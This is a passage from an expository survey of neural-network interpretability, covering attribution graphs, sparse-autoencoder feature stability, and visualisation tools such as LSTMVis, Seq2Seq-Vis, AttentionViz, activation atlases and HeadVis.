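| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
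| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person then groups the remaining nodes into supernodes. In a prompt that called for an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could make all the distinctions they needed. The published diagrams, with perhaps ten labelled boxes, therefore depend on human judgement as well as calculation.

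### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". It might have worked out that the state was Texas or memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". Both the Texas features and this group activate "say Austin", which raises the score of the answer "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model takes the intermediate step through Texas and also uses a more direct route.

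After settling the features' labels and groups, they tested this by changing activations in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it give an answer that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

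The Sacramento result is the most persuasive because nothing in the procedure guarantees it. Some of the changes inside the model are less informative, because the researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer during a test, so direct effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also give the most weight to changes in the output.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) repeated the example on Google's Gemma-2-2B and obtained a graph of 1,182 features. They cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph, and they tried to automate the grouping of features. Their software runs each feature on several related prompts, such as one that mentions Texas but not Dallas, and groups features by the tokens on which they activate most strongly. It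 placed 458 features in eight groups, while a human annotator had placed 21 features in five groups.

They then started from each of the other 49 states and tried to change the model's answer to "Austin". Amplifying the automatic Texas, Dallas and Austin groups worked for 40 states, amplifying the human groups worked for 38, and amplifying random features worked for none. Choosing features only by their influence in the graph worked for at most six. Software chose the features to suppress in both the automatic and human versions, so the human annotator's groups determined only which features to amplify.

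The automatic groups worked 72.8% of the time across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, but only 18.9% of the time on questions about painters' first names. These are best-case figures because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, though they gave the random features the same advantage. The experiment supports using labelled groups on a second model, but the painter results show that one memorable example doesn't establish how well the method works elsewhere.

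### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that this share is hard to quantify and that their published examples are successes. They say that even in those cases, the diagrams capture a small fraction of what the model does.

Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show how the model found that name by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but does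 not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Inactive features are also missing from the graph, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of a confident answer about Michael Jordan would not show the suppressed features unless the researcher thought to add them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

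Error nodes mark what the transcoder failed to capture, and nothing in the graph leads into them. When a request for malicious software was deliberately written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the model's refusal came from.

The last problem is that the transcoder may compute the right values through different steps from the original model. On one prompt, cross-layer features shorten the average path from prompt to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, which makes the graph easier to read. But when Ameisen and colleagues traced a question about Copenhagen with separate transcoders for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version showed this as a single step. If the original model also takes several steps, the cross-layer graph is wrong.

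When features were removed from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a graph's influence scores. But predictions became much worse over many layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the method for open models, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer*, can also run the interventions needed to test a graph.

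### Another dictionary for the same model

A graph of features is only as dependable as the features in it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired features from two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

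The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, where each had about 32,000, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. Training more dictionaries matched more features, but only slowly. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good written labels, so a feature with a clear dashboard may not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

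Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unshared features matter less than this suggests. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions. Removing features that almost never reappeared had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of these unstable features as stable ones. Labels for the unstable features also tended to describe word fragments or punctuation, while labels for stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings.

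They also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, one person might give positions on a map by distances north and east, and another by distances north-east and south-east. None of the directions match, but both systems describe the same map. On this view, two runs can divide the same region into different features without either being wrong.

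This makes the disagreement between dictionaries less worrying, but a dashboard shows a single direction rather than a region. The tests also measured averages over ordinary text, so a feature with little effect on average could still matter on the particular prompt a researcher is studying.

### Features just below the cutoff

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found a problem with using graphs to predict interventions. A graph includes only features that were active on the original prompt, but an intervention can activate new ones. Take a TopK autoencoder that keeps the two largest scores, and an intervention that slightly changes two of them:

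| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Graph's prediction | True activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

The graph predicts a small drop in B, but B switches off and C switches on. Li measured how often this happens in five pairs of public TopK autoencoders for three small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Most of the total change came from features switching on or off.

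Li's correction adds the predicted changes to every score, including those of inactive features, and then selects the largest again. On one pair of layers, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

Li also tested how well the corrected graph predicted the model's output, using sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. Although the corrected graph predicted features better, it predicted the output worse, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the decoded activation jumps by more than the model's real activation does. The reconstruction error normally changes to cancel the excess, but the test held that error fixed. Many of these switches between features may therefore reflect the autoencoder's cutoff rather than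 a large change in the model.

The criticism applies most clearly to TopK dictionaries. With a ReLU dictionary, where features rise gradually from zero, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, which also has abrupt thresholds, but Li did not test them or a model as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku. For any of these graphs, a researcher can find the effect of one intervention by running the model again, which Li found was exact and usually faster.

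### Maps of many features

A dictionary can have millions of features, too many to look through one dashboard at a time. A common solution is to use UMAP to plot the features' directions in two dimensions, with one dot per feature. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that such maps can separate similar features and put unrelated ones together, and that the dots overlap. They also question whether it makes sense to map every feature when many are polysemantic or of poor quality.

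The tool SAE Semantic Explorer starts from a list of concepts chosen by people, such as animals and foods. It retrieves features with matching labels from Neuronpedia and shows them in a UMAP plot beside a ball mapper diagram. For the second diagram, the software draws balls of a fixed radius around selected points in the original high-dimensional space until every point lies in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a point. The lines therefore show closeness in the original space, and readers can ignore the nodes' positions on the screen.

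In Gemma-2-2B, features for food and electronic devices were mixed in the first layer and mostly separate in the last. One node contained sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals. In another case, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP plot. Yan and colleagues present only a few such cases. Their maps also depend on the automatic labels, because a feature with a bad label may never appear. A search for "fox" mainly found features about Fox News.

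Ameisen and colleagues tried to map the connections between features rather than their positions. They calculated how strongly one feature's output feeds another's input, regardless of the prompt. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, because two features can have a large weight between them and never be active together. Emphasising connections between features that are often active together made them easier to interpret, but this hides cases where one feature prevents another from activating. The clearest map covered only the 2,931 features in the 18-layer model that are involved in two-digit addition. In it, features for particular numbers fed features for combinations such as 6 + 9, which fed features for sums ending in 5.

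## What have interpretability and interface researchers built together?

The researchers who devised attribution graphs also built the displays for viewing them. Other displays come from visual analytics, a field that designs interactive displays for exploring complex data, or from human-computer interaction, the wider study of how people use computers. Researchers in these fields usually start by interviewing the people a display is for, then show them rough prototypes and observe what they do with the finished tool. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) recommends similar care to anyone who explains models. A good chart lets readers see what they would otherwise have to work out, and whether it succeeds depends on the reader and the task.

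### Who uses a display, why and when

Hohman and colleagues organised their survey around six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. They found four main reasons to visualise a network: to understand it, debug it, choose between versions of it and teach people how it works. They sorted users into three overlapping groups by how much they know about neural networks.

| Group | Typical aim | Example |
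|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Monitor training and fix faults | TensorBoard, Google's display of a network's structure and training progress |
| Model users | Apply known kinds of network to their own problems | ActiVis and LSTMVis, described below |
| Non-experts | Learn what a neural network is | TensorFlow Playground, where visitors train a tiny network in a web browser |

If a display shows during training that a network has stopped learning, developers can end the run and save computing time. Researchers mostly use saliency maps and feature visualisations after training, to find out what the network has learned.

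The survey found that few developer tools were widely used, and named TensorBoard as arguably the best known. Many teams consulted experts before building a tool and then demonstrated it on examples, but only some tested it with users. Most papers from the AI community had no user study.

Interviews can reveal needs that a designer would not have guessed. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including banks, hospitals and social-media firms. They identified three roles: people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use their results. People in these roles did much of the interpretation together. They had to compare their ideas of what a model was doing and learn to trust each other as well as the model, so a display designed for one person working alone meets only some of their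 needs.

The researchers found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of the 22 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the people who build models than about the people subject to the models' decisions.

### LSTMVis

Karpathy and colleagues had coloured text by the value of one memory cell, which helps only after someone has found an interesting cell. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) reversed the procedure by letting the user select some words and then finding the cells that are active on them. Hendrik Strobelt, Sebastian Gehrmann, Hanspeter Pfister and Alexander Rush, all at Harvard, planned the tool in meetings with a language-processing group and a computational-biology group. They designed it for "architects", who invent new networks, and "trainers", who apply known ones to their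 own field. They left "end users" of finished networks for later.

Their first prototype showed all the cells as a heatmap, with a row for each cell. This made neighbouring rows look related, although the order of the cells means nothing to the network. The second drew each cell as a line that rises and falls along the text, and users selected cells by marking ranges of values on the plot. That was laborious and drew attention away from the words. In the final version, users select directly on the text and set a threshold above which a cell counts as "on". Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.3, where the user has selected "a little prince":

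| Cell | "saw" | "a" | "little" | "prince" | On for the whole phrase | Also off at "saw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No | – |

Cells A and B are on throughout the phrase. If the user also requires a cell to be off just before the phrase, only A remains. The software then searches the dataset for other stretches of text where the selected cells are on, and lists the 50 best matches. It ranks them by how many selected cells are on, and breaks ties in favour of stretches where fewer other cells are on. If the matches have something in common, the user can guess what the cells track.

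In a network trained on newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" brought up only other noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues noted that the tool could not confirm this pattern, so they separately recorded which cells were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated dataset. A PCA plot of the results separated the two types. As with a probe, this shows that the cells contain information about phrase type, but not that the network uses it.

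They also helped to answer how common interpretable cells are, a question the coloured passages from *War and Peace* had left open. In networks trained on text or DNA, single cells rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Cells were easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 guitar chords, where some switched on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved.

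The team released the tool in June 2016, before publishing the finished paper, so that users could influence the design. A genomics researcher saw it and got in touch. His network predicted where proteins bind to DNA, and the team added zooming and rows of annotations that users could switch on and off to meet his needs. With the tool, he saw that one layer of his network was using very few of its cells and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned layer of detectors. He used these observations in designing later experiments.

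About 5,600 people visited the website in the first week. Over 300 days, however, only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those only repeated the examples from the introductory video. The signs of use are better among programmers, more than 95 of whom copied the code to modify it. Other research groups used the tool to study business processes and vague language in privacy policies.

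### Finding the fault in a translation

Strobelt and Gehrmann led a larger team, with Michael Behrisch and Adam Perer joining Pfister and Rush, that built a tool for debugging translation networks. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, describe an analyst whose network translates a German sentence as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets." The original says that it gets dark in the streets, but the network has lost the word "dunkel", meaning dark. The analyst uses the display to check five stages in turn:

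| Stage | Possible fault | Evidence in the display |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the German words | The vector for "dunkel" is wrong | Its nearest neighbours in the training data mostly involve the same word, so it seems fine |
| Decode the English so far | The network is not ready for "dark" | Similar states in the training data lead to "dark", "darker" or "darkness" |
| Attend to the German | The network draws on the wrong word | A thick line links "gets" to "dunkel" |
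| Predict the next word | "Dark" is improbable | "Dark" is almost as probable as "to" |
| Search for the best sentence | The search drops "dark" too early | "Dark" never appears in the search tree |

The last stage, beam search, keeps a fixed number of partial translations at each step and discards the rest. Suppose "to" has a probability of 0.41 and "dark" 0.40, and the best completion has a probability of 0.3 after "to" and 0.8 after "dark". The full translations then score 0.41 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12 and 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. A search that keeps only one candidate chooses "to" and misses the higher-scoring translation.

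The analyst clicks on "dark" to force the network to use it, and the network then completes the sentence correctly. This is much stronger evidence than a thick attention line because it tests a change to the network's output. Users can also redirect the attention weights and see the effect, which they couldn't do in BertViz. But the tool's developers made up the analyst and the scenario, so the example shows what users can do with the display without showing how often they succeed.

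To show what a vector means, the tool finds the most similar vectors from 50,000 training sentences. A convincing list of neighbours may reflect the dataset more than the network, as with the top examples for BERT's neurons.

The team's two groups of experts sometimes disagreed about the design. The machine-learning researchers rejected line charts of the network's internal states as too noisy. The visualisation researchers then proposed small boxes showing how close each state's neighbours were, but the boxes looked much alike and did not help anyone form a hypothesis. The final version shows the most probable next words, with bars for their probabilities. Strobelt and colleagues planned to make the tool the standard display for OpenNMT, the translation software it ran on.

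### A tool inside Facebook

Minsuk Kahng and Duen Horng Chau of Georgia Tech built ActiVis with Pierre Andrews and Aditya Kalro of Facebook, for Facebook's engineers and data scientists. They wanted users to be able to compare single inputs with groups of inputs, such as one misclassified sentence with all the sentences of the same class. ActiVis shows the neuron activations for both in a single table, and users can define the groups by label, by a property of the input or by an intermediate result.

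The group view matters because one input can be unusual. A neuron with an activation of 4 on a misclassified question is worth investigating if it averages 0.5 on correctly classified questions. If it averages 4 on those too, it probably doesn't explain the mistake.

Facebook deployed ActiVis on its internal system, where engineers could use it on models they were already working with. Hohman and colleagues report in their survey that Facebook's engineers and data scientists often used visual analytics in their normal work. This is better evidence of adoption than website visits, though Kahng and Chau, who helped create ActiVis, also co-wrote the survey.

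### All the attention heads at once

BertViz and similar tools show attention for one text at a time, so a user has to look through many texts to see whether a head always behaves the same way. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined many texts in one plot. The Harvard team included Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote the interactive essay on t-SNE. The team began by interviewing five machine-learning researchers, who wanted to compare attention heads and spot odd behaviour. One complained that many existing tools were too overwhelming to learn.

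Attention weights depend on the products of query and key vectors, so the team plotted both kinds of vector as dots in the same space, where nearby dots would usually represent tokens with strong attention between them. Two adjustments make this work better without changing the attention weights.

The first moves all the keys by the same amount. Take a head with vectors of one component, a query of 2 and keys of 5 and 6:

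| | Query | Keys | Products | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5, 6 | 10, 12 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| Keys moved by −4 | 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| Query doubled, keys halved | 4 | 0.5, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.12, 0.88 |

The weights depend only on the difference between the products, which is 2 in every row. Yeh and colleagues therefore moved the keys so that their centre matched that of the queries. The last row shows the second adjustment, which multiplies all the queries by a number and divides all the keys by the same number. The software selects the number that makes distance agree best with attention, giving most importance to nearby pairs.

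Distance matched the product of query and key well, with an average rank correlation of −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2. A correlation of −1 would mean that closer pairs always have larger products. But the team calculated these distances before t-SNE or UMAP flattened the vectors into two or three dimensions, so the correlations don't account for any distortion from the flattening. One of the researchers who tried the tool asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

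AttentionViz displays all 144 heads of a model as a grid of small plots. Several heads in BERT's third layer form spirals. The team coloured the dots by position in the sentence and found that position changed steadily along the spiral. The attention patterns for single sentences confirmed that these heads link each token to the next one. In a vision transformer, the team found one head that sorted image patches by brightness and another that sorted them by hue.

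For two findings, the plots suggested where to look, and a separate calculation or experiment provided the evidence. The team used the tool to find a head in the vision transformer in which each patch attended only to itself. They then calculated a correlation of 0.94 between the weights that produce its queries and those that produce its keys. They also noticed that queries and keys in GPT-2 often had very different lengths, which none of the experts could explain. Other researchers later linked uncontrolled query and key lengths to unstable training.

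Only four experts evaluated the tool, two of them from the original interviews. They saw a demonstration and heard the team's findings before giving their opinions. They liked the grid best, and two noticed without prompting that many GPT-2 heads direct most of their attention to the first token. But one worried that seeing every head would be overwhelming, and others asked for ways to add their own data or test a hypothesis. Like BertViz, the tool leaves out value vectors, so it can't show how much information a head moves.

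### Checking thousands of feature labels

Sparse autoencoders created a newer problem for interface designers, because language models now both write and score feature labels with little human checking. Neuronpedia's dashboards do little to help people decide which of the thousands of features to check. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that directs experts to features worth inspecting and helps them work out what went wrong.

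DECODE collects labels from three language-model setups and scores them with three measures. It treats agreement between them as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists compare the judgements of several people who have read the same interviews. The expert then sorts features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Autoencoder |
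| Noisy activation | The examples have nothing in common | Autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The labels overlook a shared spelling or word ending | Label writer |
| Missed context | The labels overlook a shared topic or tone | Label writer |
| Well explained | The labels fit the examples | None |

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If a feature responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" and its label mentions friendship and letters, a better prompt for the label writer might produce the label "misspelled words". If two features each respond to an arbitrary half of mathematical vocabulary, rewriting their labels won't help. Each may also look clear on its own dashboard, so DECODE shows similar features in pairs before the questions about their labels.

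There are too many features for an expert to sort by hand, so a classifier learns from the expert's decisions and labels the rest. The system first suggests typical features for the expert to judge, then features near the boundary between categories, then features that several classifiers label differently. The expert can categorise the whole dictionary with little work this way, but the method assumes that features with similar scores belong in the same category.

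Kim and colleagues tested the system with three domain experts on 16,384 features and concluded that it could identify failures efficiently and trace them to their source. There is no list of correct labels to compare the results with, and agreement between language models is an imperfect substitute because, as the developers acknowledge, the models may share biases. They add the scores as a second check, but language models produce those too. The experts' judgements are therefore the most valuable part of the process, but three people can make only a limited number of them.

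### New ideas or abandoned demonstrations?

Defenders of this kind of work argue that designing an interface can produce new ways of thinking about a network that outlast the software. Olah and colleagues reported that designing the displays for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* led them to attribution between hidden layers. Another example is the concept activation vector, which Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. A user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and asks whether it affects an answer, such as "zebra", instead of asking which pixels mattered.

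The user supplies pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures. The software records a layer's activations for both sets and trains a simple classifier to separate them. The direction v that points from the random pictures towards the stripes, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, is the concept activation vector. For a photograph x, the sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

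S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the layer's activations, h calculates the score for "zebra" from them, and ∇h is the gradient. A positive value means that a small step towards "stripes" would raise the score. The overall score for the concept is

number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0 ÷ number of zebra photographs

If four photographs have sensitivities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, the score is 0.75, because three of the four are positive. A tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one. A meaningless direction can get a high score by chance, so Kim's team compared the results with those for random sets of pictures.

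The idea of starting from a human concept has spread beyond the original method. Kim and colleagues describe a later tool, ConceptViz, which extends concept-driven exploration from vision models to sparse-autoencoder features. This supports the defenders' case, but it doesn't show that the interfaces built around the idea helped their users.

Critics reply that many tools appear in a paper, work on a few examples and then disappear. The low use of the LSTMVis demo and the survey's finding about adoption fit this complaint. Some of the decline also came from changes in the models. LSTMVis can in principle load any sequence of vectors, but its examples and audience came from work on recurrent networks, which transformers largely replaced within a few years. General-purpose software may have a better chance of lasting. The Language Interpretability Tool, which Google researchers introduced in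 2020, lets developers add their own models and displays. Its creators included Tolga Bolukbasi and Jasmijn Bastings, who were also among the critics of neuron examples and attention maps.

A second criticism, made by Suresh, Gomez and colleagues in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), is that many methods never specify an intended user and end up making most sense to the people who build them. They cite an earlier interview study which found that organisations said they wanted to explain models to outsiders, but only their own developers used the explanations. Arvind Satyanarayan, one of the paper's four authors, was also an interface designer of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

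Suresh and colleagues also object to Hohman and colleagues' three groups, because a scale from expert to non-expert measures only knowledge of machine learning. A doctor and a patient may both be novices on that scale, yet the doctor knows medicine and the patient knows what living with the illness is like. Suresh and colleagues suggest describing people by what they know from study, from using tools and from experience, and recording their goals separately. They tried this framework on 58 papers and found it could describe the users in all of them.

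By that standard, LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, ActiVis, AttentionViz and DECODE all serve a narrow range of researchers, engineers and specialists who already work with models. That is reasonable for a debugging tool, and the genomics researcher's experience shows that such a tool can help someone outside machine learning. But none of these tools was made for people affected by a model's decisions.

In 2024, Yida Chen, who had worked on AttentionViz, and colleagues built a dashboard for chatbot users. Beside the conversation, it shows the model's inferences about the user, such as their age, gender and education, and lets the user change them. The dashboard gets these inferences from probes of the model's activations. In a user study, participants valued seeing the inferences and felt more in control, and the display helped them notice biased answers. If changing an inference changes the answer,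 the user has some evidence that the model uses the information the probe found.

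## What does a display tell people that a number hides?

Building a tool like Seq2Seq-Vis takes far more work than reporting a score, such as the share of sentences a network translates correctly. The usual justification is that some behaviour is hard to summarise. A score can be accurate and still omit what matters, and nobody can calculate a better one without knowing what to look for.

The classic example comes from the statistician Francis Anscombe, who published four small datasets in 1973. Each has 11 points, with an average x of 9 and an average y of 7.5. In each, the correlation between x and y is about 0.82 and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x, which predicts a y of 9.5 when x is 13.

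| Dataset | Actual y at x = 13 | What a plot shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.58 | Points scattered loosely around the line |
| 2 | 8.74 | A smooth curve that rises and then falls |
| 3 | 12.74 | Ten points on a flatter line and one far above it |
| 4 | No point | Ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19 |

Other numbers would reveal the differences. An analyst who suspected a curve could add an x² term to the formula and fit the second dataset almost perfectly. But most people would suspect a curve only after seeing the plot. The argument for displays is therefore strongest at the start of an investigation, before anyone knows what to measure.

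Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) apply a similar argument to neural networks in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They complain that a typical experiment gives researchers only a few bits of feedback, namely whether the error went up or down. Their Distill article introduced a display meant to give much more feedback.

### A map of a million activations

A feature visualisation of one neuron leaves out the combinations in which neurons normally fire, and a grid of synthetic images for one photograph covers only that photograph. An activation atlas shows common combinations across many photographs. Carter and colleagues built one for a layer of GoogLeNet in four steps:

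1. Run a million training photographs through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each. This gives a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Use UMAP to place the vectors in two dimensions.
3. Lay a grid over the plot and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average, and label it with the class those activations most support.

The last step needs a slightly different objective from ordinary feature visualisation. Let v be the average vector and h the activations that the synthetic image produces. An image can score well on their product, h · v, by strongly activating a single neuron. The researchers therefore multiplied it by a power of the cosine similarity:

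(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations (10, 0) has a dot product with v of 6, and one with activations (3, 4) has a dot product of 5, so the first image ranks higher even though it does not activate the second neuron. Their cosine similarities with v are 0.6 and 1. With n = 1, each dot product is multiplied by its cosine similarity, which gives scores of 3.6 and 5, so the second image ranks higher.

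In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads in one corner give way to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, sand and water. Text and people appear on the other side.

The atlas is also a summary, so it hides things too. If a cell contains the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), the image represents their average, (2, 2), which neither photograph produced. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong grid size can hide important features, that the layout depends on UMAP's settings, and that an atlas covers only what the sampled photographs contain. They tried clustering the original vectors instead of flattening them first, but judged the resulting images less interpretable. They also found it hard to learn anything from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models, so someone trying to improve a network still needs the error rate.

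### The baseball and the whale

The researchers also made atlases that compare two classes. Each shows the activations that support either class, arranged horizontally by which class they support more. In the atlas comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one image on the scuba side was round, shiny and metallic, and it also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In the atlas comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", an image on the shark side looked like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a ball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

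If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale might make the network label it a shark. When the researchers tried it, a small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They would not have thought of this experiment from the classifier's accuracy alone.

Because success on one photograph could be a fluke, the researchers tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 40% of the photographs, or about half with the best corner and size for each. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether the effect came only from covering up evidence for the original class.

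Noodles were less effective at turning a "frying pan" into a "wok". The display had suggested this weaker effect, because the noodle-like images were nearer the middle of the plot.

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every comparison produced a usable patch and that they tested only one network. Patches designed by optimisation to fool a classifier work much more reliably, but the atlas revealed weaknesses that the researchers had not known to look for. The experiment supports that claim, although it tested only the network's answers and did not isolate the detector to confirm that it responds to both baseballs and sharks.

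### One attention head with three behaviours

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing attention heads in language models. Researchers often discover a head through one narrow task, and its score on that task doesn't measure what else the head does. HeadVis instead shows the head's attention on passages from a broad dataset.

The user picks an attention head from a scatter plot and reads passages in which each token is coloured by the largest attention weight it gives to any other token. Pointing at a token shows which tokens it attends to. The free version, Anthropic's *headvis*, samples passages from ten ranges of activation, so users can see weak examples as well as strong ones.

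With a sparse dictionary of features, the tool can also divide one attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the token gathering information, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the token it might draw on, and mᵢⱼ is how well the head matches the two features. If the activations were 2 and 3 and the match 0.5, the pair would add 3 to the score. In one poem, a head linked "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The most important pair was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted another line break, so it seemed to help the model end a line after a rhyme.

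Luger and colleagues used the same tool to look at a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had found that it helps the model calculate the width of a line of text. Browsing revealed two other behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A text with fixed-width lines | From a line break to an earlier line break |
| Years | 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
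| Long words | "interpretability", which the model reads as "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

Three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw of the attention head at work, and these behaviours formed separate clusters in PCA plots of the head's vectors. The researchers use such plots only to suggest hypotheses. A more direct test would be to split the head into three, one for each behaviour, and check whether the three together reproduce the original head.

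When the researchers put different years into a fixed prompt, they found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, so the examples had suggested that the head treats them all alike, as had the feature pairs for individual years.

A viewer could easily miss this cutoff because the display draws attention to places where the head is active. Dates such as 1990 are common in ordinary text, but someone browsing would have to notice that 13 years were missing from the strong examples. Testing every year is simple and finds the cutoff immediately. Still, nobody would have thought to test years on a head known for measuring lines if browsing had not shown that it responds to them.

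### The head that attends to the odd one out

Another head, in a middle layer, attended mostly between places, people and sports teams, but two passages were puzzling. In one, it attended from "Ivory", part of "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". In the other, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known as a Nets player. This suggested that the head was not simply linking teams to their own players.

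The researchers wrote sentences in which one item did not belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in the same country when one was not. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

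They also found that the head does this by suppressing the cities that belong to the country. A country's query vector tends to point away from the key vectors of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, while its similarity to foreign cities averages about zero. Because attention weights must sum to one, suppressing the matching cities leaves more weight for the foreign one. If four matching cities each had a score of −2 and the foreign city a score of 0, and there were no other tokens, the foreign city would get a weight of 0.65 and the others about 0.09 each.

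The 98% figure applies only to the generated sentences, so it makes the explanation look more complete than it is. When Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary passages, some examples had nothing to do with places. Others showed attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated one part of what the head does.

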